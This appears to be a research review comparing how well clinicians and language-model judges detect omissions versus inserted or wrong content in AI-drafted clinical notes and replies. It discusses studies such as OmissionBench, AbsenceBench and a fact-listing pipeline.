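Joshua Biro and colleagues planted that same mistake and three others in AI-drafted replies to patients for *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, a 2025 experiment separate from their audit of AI scribes. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinics read 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply they could edit before sending. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. Two were factual: a misspelt drug name and outdated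 advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were missed emergencies. One draft overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and another gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Five of the 20 flagged the missed ketoacidosis. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the results, doctors caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third.

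Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft. At least 65% missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty message without any edits, so for each of the four messages, at least a fifth of the doctors changed something in the draft and left the error in place. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

Biro's experiment is the most direct evidence that people have no special difficulty with omissions, but it was small. With 20 doctors and two errors of each kind, each detection rate is based on 40 decisions. If doctors really catch 50% of factual errors and 30% of omissions, an experiment of this size would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even if all the decisions were independent. The comparison also depends heavily on which four errors the researchers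 chose. A more obvious factual error or a less familiar emergency could have changed the result.

The drafts with omissions also contained visible errors. The ketoacidosis draft had no warning to seek urgent care, but it had a paragraph about stomach viruses that a doctor could recognise as wrong. If the draft had correctly answered one of the parent's questions and ignored a second, the doctor would have had no incorrect text to notice.

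### Radiologists checking reports for missing words

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested fewer reviewers than Biro but on many more errors. They mainly studied whether a language model could proofread Chinese emergency radiology reports, but they also had 12 radiologists read the same 100 reports for comparison. Half of the reports had no errors, and the other half contained 64 planted errors. Twelve of these were omissions and eight were "insertions", which covered wrongly added words and wrong substitutions. The rest were spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and miscellaneous slips such as wrong units.

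The 12 radiologists detected 61.8% of omissions (89 of 144) and 62.5% of insertions (60 of 96). One resident's result for omissions differs between the article's text and its table, but using the lower figure would reduce the overall rate by only about one percentage point. False alarms were uncommon; each radiologist wrongly flagged between 2 and 8 of the 100 reports. Detection rates varied much more with experience than with the type of error.

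| Radiologists | Omissions found | Insertions found |
|---|---|---|
| Four senior radiologists | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Four attending radiologists | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Four residents | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |

The senior radiologists found a larger share of the insertions than of the omissions, but the reports contained only eight insertions and 12 omissions, so a gap of this size could easily depend on which errors the researchers happened to plant.

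Readers could find these omissions without looking at the scan. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the report's findings section describes fluid in the sinuses, but its conclusion calls the study normal. In another, "no fracture" has become "fracture". Each omission leaves a contradiction or an odd statement in the text, which a careful proofreader can notice in the same way as a wrong word. This may be why the two rates are so similar. The results provide little evidence about how well readers notice when a finding visible on the scan appears nowhere in the report.

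### Studies that don't separate omissions

Two other recent studies looked at how well doctors review documents, but neither shows how well they notice omissions. In the first, Peter May and colleagues planted errors in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that cancer specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors, compared with 97.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.6% for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers. It gives wrong chemotherapy regimens and inconsistent laboratory values as examples of the errors, but no separate rate for omissions. Gemini's 97.8% is therefore not evidence that it would notice missing content.

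The second study, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, is *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025). It compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital admissions, one by the patient's own doctors and one by a model. Ten residents, who didn't know which was which, had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions on a scale from −10 (strongly favouring the doctors' version) to +10 (strongly favouring the model's).

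The senior doctors rated completeness and invented content separately. The edited AI summaries scored better on completeness, by an average of 3.00 points, and slightly worse on freedom from invented content, by 0.98 points. They found no difference in invented content in 129 of the 200 comparisons. Where the doctors' version was better on this measure, the difference was usually slight.

Small and colleagues planted no errors, so nobody knows how many omissions or inventions the drafts contained before editing. The study therefore can't show whether the residents fixed omissions but let inventions through. The AI drafts were longer than the doctors' drafts, at 282 words against 226 on average, and may have been more complete before editing. On average, the residents removed about twice as many characters from the AI drafts as they added (396 and 197), while the two amounts were much closer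 for the doctors' drafts (422 and 359). Perhaps the AI drafts needed few additions, or perhaps the residents concentrated on the existing text and didn't look for what was missing.

The hospital's response was better suited to catching invented content than omissions. William Small told Becker's Hospital Review that every fact in an AI summary now links to the clinical note it came from (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*). The links make statements quick to check, but omitted facts have no links, so a reviewer who follows every link could still miss every omission.

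### How both sets of results could be right

The laboratory experiments and the studies of doctors measured different things. Experiments on the feature-positive effect measured how many trials people needed to learn a rule, and Treisman's measured how long a search took. Biro and Shen counted the errors people found. A reviewer with plenty of time might find as many omissions as false statements but take longer to do so, and a count of errors would not show the extra time. If so, reviewers should be worst at finding omissions when they are in a hurry.

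Inattention could also hide a real difference between how well doctors notice factual errors and how well they notice omissions. As an invented example, suppose doctors properly check only 40% of the AI drafts they receive, and in those drafts they catch 80% of factual errors and 60% of omissions. Over all the drafts, they would catch 32% of factual errors and 24% of omissions. Both figures are close to the "quarter to a third" in Biro's experiment, and a gap of eight percentage points would be far too small to detect with 40 decisions of each kind. The high level of trust and the many unedited messages make some version of this explanation plausible.

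It fits Shen's experiment less well. The radiologists there were proofreading, and they caught nearly two-thirds of the errors, more likely because each omission left something visibly wrong in the text. Biro's emergencies also left traces, since the advice didn't suit the patient. The laboratory tasks had no such clues. The missing line in Treisman's circles did not contradict anything else on the screen, and a fault tree without an ignition branch still looks sensible.

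Knowledge may also help people notice omissions. A student in the Tufts demonstration has no reason to expect a 4, but a doctor who reads about a child with signs of ketoacidosis can expect urgent advice and notice that the draft has none. If such expectations were decisive, experience should help more with omissions than with other errors. In Shen's results, however, senior radiologists outperformed residents by 31 percentage points on omissions and by 47 on insertions. This is a weak test of the idea, because even a junior reader may not need much knowledge of what to expect when the clue is a contradiction inside the report.

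Detection rates vary much more between tasks than between kinds of error. Fox and colleagues report that published error detection rates range from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether readers had the source. In CARE, a 2026 study of medical summaries, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. If another study reported a different detection rate for false statements, the gap would reflect differences between the two studies more than any difference between omissions and false statements.

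The evidence suggests that people have trouble noticing omissions when nothing in the text hints at the gap and they have no particular item in mind, though no study of doctors has yet isolated those cases. This evidence does not support telling reviewers that people are generally blind to omissions.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair comparison of how well people detect omissions and incorrect statements would use the same fact for both. For example, if a patient reports an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, the researchers would write one complete note, a second that omits the allergy, and a third that names the wrong drug. Each reviewer would see only one version of any note, and different reviewers would see different versions. Because both errors involve the same fact, a difference in detection could not be due to one being more important. The false-alarm rate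 would be how often reviewers reported errors in the complete notes.

Removing a fact completely from a clinical note is hard. Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in a set of notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. They also found no published figure for how well people notice that the main statement of a fact is missing when a mention remains elsewhere. The experiment could include notes with a remaining mention as a separate group to keep the comparison clear.

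Only half of the reviewers would have the transcript. Those without it could catch a missing allergy only by noticing that the note contains nothing about allergies, while a wrong drug name might look normal to them. Omissions could then be easier to find than errors of commission. The researchers would also record which parts of the transcript each reviewer opened, how long each review took, and how confident the reviewer was that something was wrong. The confidence ratings would distinguish reviewers who didn't notice a problem from those who suspected one but were reluctant to report it.

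The experiment would have to be much larger than Biro's. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40%, the researchers would need about 350 decisions on each kind of error, or roughly nine notes with each kind of error for each of 40 doctors. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, so the number needed would be somewhat higher.

If reviewers in Biro's experiment caught omissions and altered facts at equal rates because of inattention, they should have caught a smaller share of omissions than of altered facts in the notes they checked against the transcript. If the rates were equal because omissions left visible traces, the gap should appear for omissions that leave no trace and shrink for those that leave a contradiction. If careful reviewers with the transcript open catch omissions that leave no trace as often as altered facts, and as quickly, then the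 laboratory asymmetry does not apply to this kind of review.

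## Why model reviewers catch additions and pass over omissions

Language models have trouble with omissions more consistently than doctors do. In the most careful tests, models that reliably spotted added or altered text did only slightly better than chance at noticing that something was missing. One study of mental health chatbots seems to find the opposite, but much of the difference comes from how readily its judges reported each kind of error.

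### Finding deleted lines

In the simplest test, a model gets two versions of a document and has to list what is missing from the second. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed software changes), then asked 14 models to list exactly the missing lines. It scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing, so a model that copied out the whole original would score badly despite listing every missing line.

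The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on pull requests, where no model exceeded 40.0.

Fu and colleagues also ran three of the models on documents with lines inserted at the same rate. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
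| Poems, deleted lines | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Poems, inserted lines | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Pull requests, deleted lines | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Pull requests, inserted lines | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

The average gap is 56.9 points, but the choice of insertions probably exaggerates it. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompt included this information. Such lines stand out in a code change, so a model can find them without comparing the two versions, whereas finding a deleted line always takes a comparison. Inserting ordinary lines of code would have been a fairer test.

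Fu and colleagues think the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the design behind most current language models) draw on text it has already processed. Each piece of text has a "key". When the model processes a new piece, it compares a "query" with the earlier keys and takes most of its information from the best matches. An inserted line has its own keys in the edited version, but a deleted line has keys only in the original. The model processes the original first, so those keys can't reflect the later deletion.

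To test this explanation, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores helped a little less. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because showing where each gap is would help almost any reader. GPT-4.1-mini also missed or misidentified many lines even with the markers, so gaps can't be the only difficulty.

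Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters for reviewers because a document may lack only one important fact. Reasoning before answering helped only modestly, adding 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per task on average.

All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score much higher. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can review well, because a simple program can find deleted lines by comparing the two versions. A reviewer of an AI-written note has to compare it with a transcript instead of a complete note. In the transcript, the same facts appear in different words, along with many that the note doesn't need.

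### Building notes with one known omission

Fox and colleagues tested this harder task with OmissionBench, a set of clinical notes that each contain one planted error. They needed notes that were complete except for one fact. Public collections of mock consultations include reference notes written by clinicians, but all 98 that the researchers checked differed from the transcripts of their consultations in some important way. The notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

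They therefore worked from the transcripts. A model that had not seen any note listed the facts a complete note should contain and supported each with a quotation. Three further model calls checked that the transcript supported the facts, that the facts mattered clinically, and that nothing had come from elsewhere. The researchers used the list to repair the reference note, which became the "clean" twin, and removed one fact from a copy. They tested the listing method on consultations for which people had already written lists, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts.

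Removing a fact was harder than listing it. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed verification (the 44% mentioned earlier). A note may record a finding under "examination" and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. Deleting only the first mention leaves the fact in the note, but deleting both can leave the diagnosis with no apparent basis. Important facts are especially hard to remove, since about half of the critical facts that a scribe could plausibly get wrong appeared more than once. When the researchers left a trace on purpose, 114 of 151 attempts passed.

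OmissionBench includes partial removals because a benchmark with only complete ones would be unrepresentative. The main evaluation set has 293 notes with omissions. In 150 of them the fact is completely gone, in 86 a fragment of it remains, and in 57 the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The set also has 202 notes with commissions and 112 clean twins.

### Eight ways to prompt a judge

Fox and colleagues made eight judges from the same GPT model by varying the question, the answer format and the number of answers. They asked some judges only whether the transcript supported everything in the note ("support only") and asked the others also whether anything important was missing ("support and completeness"). Some judges answered yes or no, and the others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers used a single answer from some judges and combined eight answers from each of the others.

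| Prompt and answer | Answers used | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
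| Support and completeness, yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge was far better at distinguishing a note from its clean version when the error was a commission than when it was an omission. The low omission scores in the first four rows are unsurprising, because those prompts didn't ask about omissions. The last four rows are better evidence, because those prompts did ask about missing information and paired discrimination on omissions still only ranged from 0.54 to 0.63.

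Most of the failures were ties. When the judge gave a single score for both support and completeness, it rated the note with the omission lower than the same note with the fact included in 27% of pairs, higher in about 10% and the same in 63%.

In ordinary use, judges have no twin to compare a note with, and their results are worse. The AUC for omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58 for all eight judges. Two of them flagged at least 40% of notes with omissions, but they also flagged almost a third of the clean ones.

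The partial omissions lower these scores, and a doctor might reasonably accept some of those notes, but they don't explain the whole gap. Even when no trace of the fact remained, the best judge scored 0.69, compared with 0.94 for commissions. It scored 0.53 when the note stated the fact elsewhere. It also scored 0.68 on critical omissions and 0.57 on minor ones.

To check whether the high scores on commissions came from planting errors that were too obvious, the researchers ran the best judge on MEDEC, a collection of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, none of them omissions. The judge's AUC was 0.81, even though it had no transcript to consult, compared with 0.58 for omissions on OmissionBench.

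### Why better prompts and repeated votes did little

Each of the three choices slightly improved paired discrimination on omissions. Asking about completeness added 0.05 on average, asking for a score instead of yes or no added another 0.05, and combining eight answers added 0.04. The effect on the decision threshold was much larger. Asking about completeness raised both detections and false alarms, while asking for a score lowered both.

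A prompt that mentions omissions makes a judge more likely to report one, but does not help it identify which notes have them. On MEDEC, adding a question about completeness raised the detection rate from 87.8% to 96.8% and the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%, while the AUC barely changed. Repeated votes average out random variation between answers, but if a missing fact does not affect the typical answer, it will have little effect on the average either.

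One change in wording raised detection without adding false alarms. Fox and colleagues tested a judge from their own company's product, whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting this exclusion lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but telling the judge to report clinically important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts. Even with the best prompt, the judge missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, and its paired discrimination was only 0.56.

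The researchers also tried GEPA, an automated method in which a model studies a judge's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Starting from the best of the eight judges, GEPA produced a prompt that improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations held out for the final test. In another run, GEPA rewrote the prompt for a judge that checks one fact at a time. The new prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Random variation can look like improvement on a small test set, so optimising a judge's prompt requires a large enough set of held-out consultations.

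### What reasoning and a different model changed

An earlier GEPA run had produced a more promising prompt, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. The judge lacked the space to do this because, like all the judges described so far, it answered without reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose these limits to match what companies spend on such checks in practice.

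They later gave several prompts a larger budget and tested them on 151 pairs. The table shows paired discrimination on omissions.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support and completeness, one score | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GEPA's "list, then check" prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Turning on reasoning helped two of the three prompts more than any earlier change did. Prompt optimisation may therefore have failed partly because of the settings, but the researchers did not repeat it with reasoning on. Reasoning did not close the gap between omissions and commissions. Scores on commissions also rose, though this test included only 20 of them. When the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the judges continued to perform at chance.

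The researchers also ran two of the eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a different model family. The gap remained, with paired discrimination of 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. However, Gemini was more useful than the GPT model on single notes. When asked for one score covering support and completeness, Gemini flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones, while the GPT model flagged 4.7% and 5.7% with the same prompt. Users can't turn Gemini's reasoning off completely, so a small amount of reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

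This result limits what one can conclude from the eight judges. Both model families were better at catching commissions than omissions, but only one failed almost completely on single notes. A stronger model with an ordinary prompt can catch some omissions at an acceptable false-alarm rate, though Gemini still missed four out of five.

### Planted errors and commercial interests

Planted omissions may differ from those AI scribes make. When Fox and colleagues ran the best of the eight judges on 261 notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 29.9% of notes with a confirmed omission and 9.8% of notes with no confirmed error. This gap is much wider than on the benchmark, where the rates were 8.3% and 6.5%. However, faulty notes from real scribes often contain several errors, and this judge returns only a number, so it may have marked some notes down for an invented statement rather than the omission.

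The omission labels also lack an outside check. Models produced the fact lists and verified the removals, and the one physician who reviewed samples of the work co-wrote the paper. The researchers built all the commissions at an earlier stage than most of the omissions, which could affect the comparison. The gap widened slightly when they used only the newer omissions, so the difference in timing is unlikely to be its main cause.

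Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and one of the methods they recommend is their own design, so a finding that ordinary judges fail is convenient for them. But their product's own judge was among the weakest on omissions, with a paired score of 0.52. They also released the benchmark, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results.

### Judging whether a chatbot's answer is complete

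*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. It tested whether three models could identify incomplete answers to patients' medical questions, using three scoring methods that ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. One data set had 540 answers in which clinicians had marked omissions and rated how harmful they were. The other had 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a large medical benchmark.

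The judges' AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on the first set and 0.50 to 0.66 on the second. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

Adding examples to the prompt mostly moved the threshold. With a five-point scale, for instance, Llama 3.3's detection rate on HealthBench rose from 27% to 68%, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. With the three-point scale, however, examples raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 and lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58.

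Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, the judge fully identified the clinician's concern in only 24.6% of cases and gave entirely different reasons in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Revising the answer to address the judge's comments would not have fixed the problem the clinician raised.

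DeLucia and colleagues also examined why judges passed answers that clinicians considered incomplete. With the three-point scale, the judges gave no sign of detecting the omission in 77.0% of these cases. Adding examples to the prompt reduced this to 49.9%, but the judges more often mentioned the omission and dismissed it as minor. These failures resemble radiologists' recognition and decision errors.

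The study didn't test commissions, so it can't show that omissions are harder for these judges to catch than commissions. Its task also differs from checking a note against a transcript, because the judge has to know what a good answer would contain. Clinicians may disagree about that, which would lower the AUC of even a good judge. GPT-4.1 produced the HealthBench labels by applying clinicians' criteria, which is a further weakness. When the judges received the same criteria as a checklist, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, but the researchers set this result aside as circular.

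### A study in which judges flagged more omissions

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Models asked to find both kinds of error in mental health chatbots' replies flagged a much larger share of the omissions than of the hallucinations. The paper's examples include a reply that recommends an invented drug (a hallucination) and a reply to someone thinking about self-harm that doesn't mention a crisis line or professional help (an omission).

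The table adds false-alarm rates, which follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that the study reports.

| Judge | Hallucinations flagged | False alarms for hallucination | Omissions flagged | False alarms for omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 3% | 72% | 51% |
| o3 | 8% | 2% | 86% | 76% |

The judges seldom flagged hallucinations but readily flagged omissions. GPT-4o-mini was about 55% accurate on both tasks, where guessing would give 50%, so it was no better at recognising omissions than hallucinations. GPT-5 was somewhat better at telling which replies had omissions than which had hallucinations, but it wrongly flagged half of the replies that had no omission. The figures for o3 are less certain, because the paper's text gives a detection rate of 100% for omissions and its table gives 86%.

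The task may also have made hallucinations unusually hard to find. The judges were given only the user's message and the reply, so they had no source to check a doubtful claim against, whereas general knowledge can be enough to detect a missing crisis line. The lack of a source can't be the whole explanation, since the best judge in OmissionBench did well on MEDEC without one.

Hussain and colleagues got better results by having a model rate each reply on features such as vagueness and professional tone, then training conventional classifiers on the ratings. These classifiers detected hallucinations better than omissions, with best AUCs of 0.91 and 0.69 respectively on a public set of 994 conversations.

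## Listing what should be there and checking each item

A model asked whether a note is missing anything has nothing in particular to look for. Fox and colleagues had more success with specific questions. In their method, one model lists the facts in the transcript that belong in the note, and another checks whether the note contains each of them. At a low false-alarm rate, this finds far more omissions than any of their eight ordinary judges, but still misses most omissions. It also can't detect the omission of a fact that isn't on the list, so its results depend heavily on who writes the list.

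### From transcript to flag

The full method, which Fox and colleagues call a pipeline, has five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, with evidence for each. It does not see the note.
2. A second model audits the list against the transcript. It drops facts that are unsupported, duplicated or too minor for a note, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
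3. A third model reads the note and the list, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The second model looks again for the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact.
5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The model doesn't see the note in the first two steps, so the note can't influence the list. A model that had read a note that omitted an allergy might leave the allergy off the list too. The program searches each prompt in these steps for passages from the note and stops if it finds one. In step 3, it hides the severity grades because the model might otherwise look harder for critical facts. Each fact has a number, so the program can tell if the model has skipped one and ask again.

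The first step produced an average of 39.2 facts per note, and the audit reduced this to 37.6. The second look in step 4 overturned 79 of 299 "absent" verdicts, but it made no measurable difference to how well the pipeline distinguished faulty notes from clean ones. A shorter, two-stage version skips the audit and the second look, and labels each fact only as present or absent. It can't use the rule in step 5 because it has no severity grades.

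### A missing allergy

Suppose a patient with an infected cut tells the doctor that she is allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin. The doctor prescribes a different antibiotic, and the AI scribe's note leaves out the allergy. The audited list has 38 facts, including these four:

| Fact from the transcript | Severity | Verdict on the note |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to clindamycin | Critical | Absent |
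| The doctor prescribed flucloxacillin for seven days | Critical | Present |
| The patient should return if the redness spreads | Critical | Present |
| The patient works in an office | Supporting | Absent |

Under Fox and colleagues' rubric, a fact is critical if an error in it could plausibly change what the next clinician does, or would remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk. The allergy meets this standard even though the doctor didn't prescribe clindamycin, because the next doctor might. The patient's job makes the record more complete but is unlikely to change her care. The pipeline therefore flags the note for the allergy but not for leaving out her job.

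One note in the benchmark omitted a clindamycin allergy. The best of the eight ordinary judges passed the note in all three runs, while the pipeline identified the missing allergy. Fox and colleagues gave a physician this note and nine others on which the two methods disagreed, without revealing which method had reached which verdict. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician was a co-author, and a sample of only disagreements can't show how often the pipeline is right overall.

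### Why an average hides the missing fact

A simpler way to use the verdicts is to calculate coverage, the share of listed facts that the note contains, and flag notes that score too low. In the example, the note has 36 of the 38 facts, so its coverage is 94.7%. Adding the allergy would raise this only to 97.4%. A note that included the allergy but left out three minor details would score 92.1%, so any threshold that flagged the note without the allergy would also flag this harmless one.

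The same thing happened in Fox and colleagues' tests, although their coverage score gave critical facts more weight. Clean notes scored 95.3% on average, and notes with omissions scored 92.9%. On 131 notes with omissions and 47 clean ones, a coverage threshold that wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean notes caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging any note with an absent critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Both methods used the same verdicts, and because the false-alarm rates were equal, the gain did not come from a lower decision threshold.

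The 2.1% comes from a single clean note, so it is a rough estimate. The note left out the patient's age, 74, which was in the transcript. The physician considered the age a supporting fact, and the researchers counted the flag as a false alarm. They also devised the rule after seeing the results of this test, which could have made the rule look better than it is. However, it caught 27.8% of the 162 benchmark omissions that they had not used to devise it.

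The rule works only if the severity grades are reasonable. Extending it to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but the rule then also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. The grades themselves may be too severe. The physician regraded ten of the absent facts that the audit had called critical and at first agreed about only one. After seeing the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical and graded the other four as supporting.

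### The pipeline and the single prompt

Fox and colleagues' second method is GEPA's "list, then check" prompt, which does both steps in a single model call. With high reasoning, the model gave more than 90% of clean notes a perfect 10, so they flagged every note that scored below 10. They ran this "evolved prompt" three times on each note and took the majority verdict.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
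|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 |
| Pipeline with the critical-fact rule | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 per call |

The pipeline caught 39.7% of critical omissions, and the evolved prompt caught 58.9%. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the pipeline would flag 37 of those 150, along with 23 complete notes. The evolved prompt would flag 55 of the 150, along with 53 complete notes, so almost half of its flags would be false.

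The difference in cost is smaller than it looks in the table. The $0.046 is the cost of one call, but the detection rate comes from three calls. A single call caught slightly more omissions, between 38.6% and 41.0%, with false alarms between 6.2% and 9.8%. The audit accounts for 71% of the pipeline's cost, and the program needs to make and audit the list only once per consultation. With about four notes to check per consultation, as in the benchmark, the pipeline's cost falls to $0.14 per note.

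The pipeline's flag also names the missing fact, grades its severity and quotes the transcript, so a reviewer can settle the matter quickly. Fox and colleagues treat the evolved prompt's flag as only a score, although the prompt also asks the model to list what is missing. Users also cannot make the evolved prompt as cautious as the pipeline without losing most of its benefit, because most of the faulty notes it catches score exactly 9, and the next stricter cut-off reduces detection to 14.3%.

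It isn't clear how much of the evolved prompt's performance comes from its instruction to list facts. An ordinary prompt that asked for one score matched its paired discrimination when given the same reasoning budget. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary prompt would also give clean notes a 10, which would allow a similar rule. The pipeline's advantage also shrinks when the ordinary judge is better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro doing the checking, the pipeline caught 22.1% of notes with omissions and an ordinary prompt caught 16.5%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

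The benchmark may favour the pipeline because its makers also listed facts from transcripts, and used the same model to do it. To test for this, Fox and colleagues tried a simpler recipe with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts. Its coverage score did about as well as the two-stage pipeline on paired discrimination (0.80 and 0.79), so the shared model is unlikely to explain the pipeline's success. But the recipe flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because it listed about 62 facts per consultation without auditing them and flagged a note if any was missing.

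### The list and the separate verdicts

Unlike an ordinary judge, the pipeline has a list of facts and gives a verdict on each one. To separate the two effects, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's audited list but still asked for one score for the whole note. Paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. The two-stage pipeline, using a similar list, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the gain and the separate verdicts for the rest.

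The split is approximate. The judge with the list was run only once, and its score fell within the range of the best ordinary judge's three runs without a list (0.531 to 0.649). More reasoning helped, but the judge with both the list and a high reasoning budget still reached only 0.699. Without the extra reasoning, it gave the 198 test notes only four different scores, so most missing facts could not have changed the score.

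Dividing the judgement into parts does not help if the parts are still vague. G-Eval, an established method that scores several general qualities separately, reached only 0.568 on omissions. A judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation reached 0.647. Its list may have been too short, but the pipeline did as well with 39 facts as the simpler recipe did with 62, so a very long list isn't necessary.

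### Invented content and facts that appear twice

A list of what a note should contain does little to help find statements that don't belong there. The pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on commissions, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary judge. In ten pairs where the faulty note contained an invented fact, the pipeline usually scored that note higher than the clean version, though ten pairs are too few to be sure. Anyone using the pipeline would need a second judge to look for unsupported statements. The evolved prompt, which also tells the model to check the note's statements against the transcript, scored 0.98 on commissions.

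Both methods fail when someone deletes the main statement of a fact but the note repeats the fact elsewhere. The benchmark has 57 such notes. The pipeline flagged none of them and the evolved prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

Some of these notes may not deserve a flag. Under the two-stage pipeline's instructions, a presence check should accept a fact even if it is in an unexpected section, so passing these notes is intended. But in 55 of the 61 cases that Fox and colleagues built, the remaining mention was under a different heading from the deleted one. A doctor who looks only at the allergy section could miss an allergy mentioned under the treatment plan. The researchers suggest calculating coverage separately for each section, but they have not tested this.

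### Notes from commercial scribes

Each faulty note in the benchmark has one planted error, but notes from real products can have gaps throughout. Fox and colleagues therefore tried both methods on the 261 scribe notes they had used to test the best ordinary judge. Their review panel had confirmed omissions in 87 notes and found no error in the other 174.

| Method | Detection on benchmark | False alarms on benchmark | Detection on scribe notes | False alarms on scribe notes |
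|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection roughly doubled, but false alarms rose seven- or eightfold. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts per scribe note and 1.1 per benchmark note, which suggests the scribe notes were less complete overall. Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions, because the panel rejected any finding it could defensibly refute.

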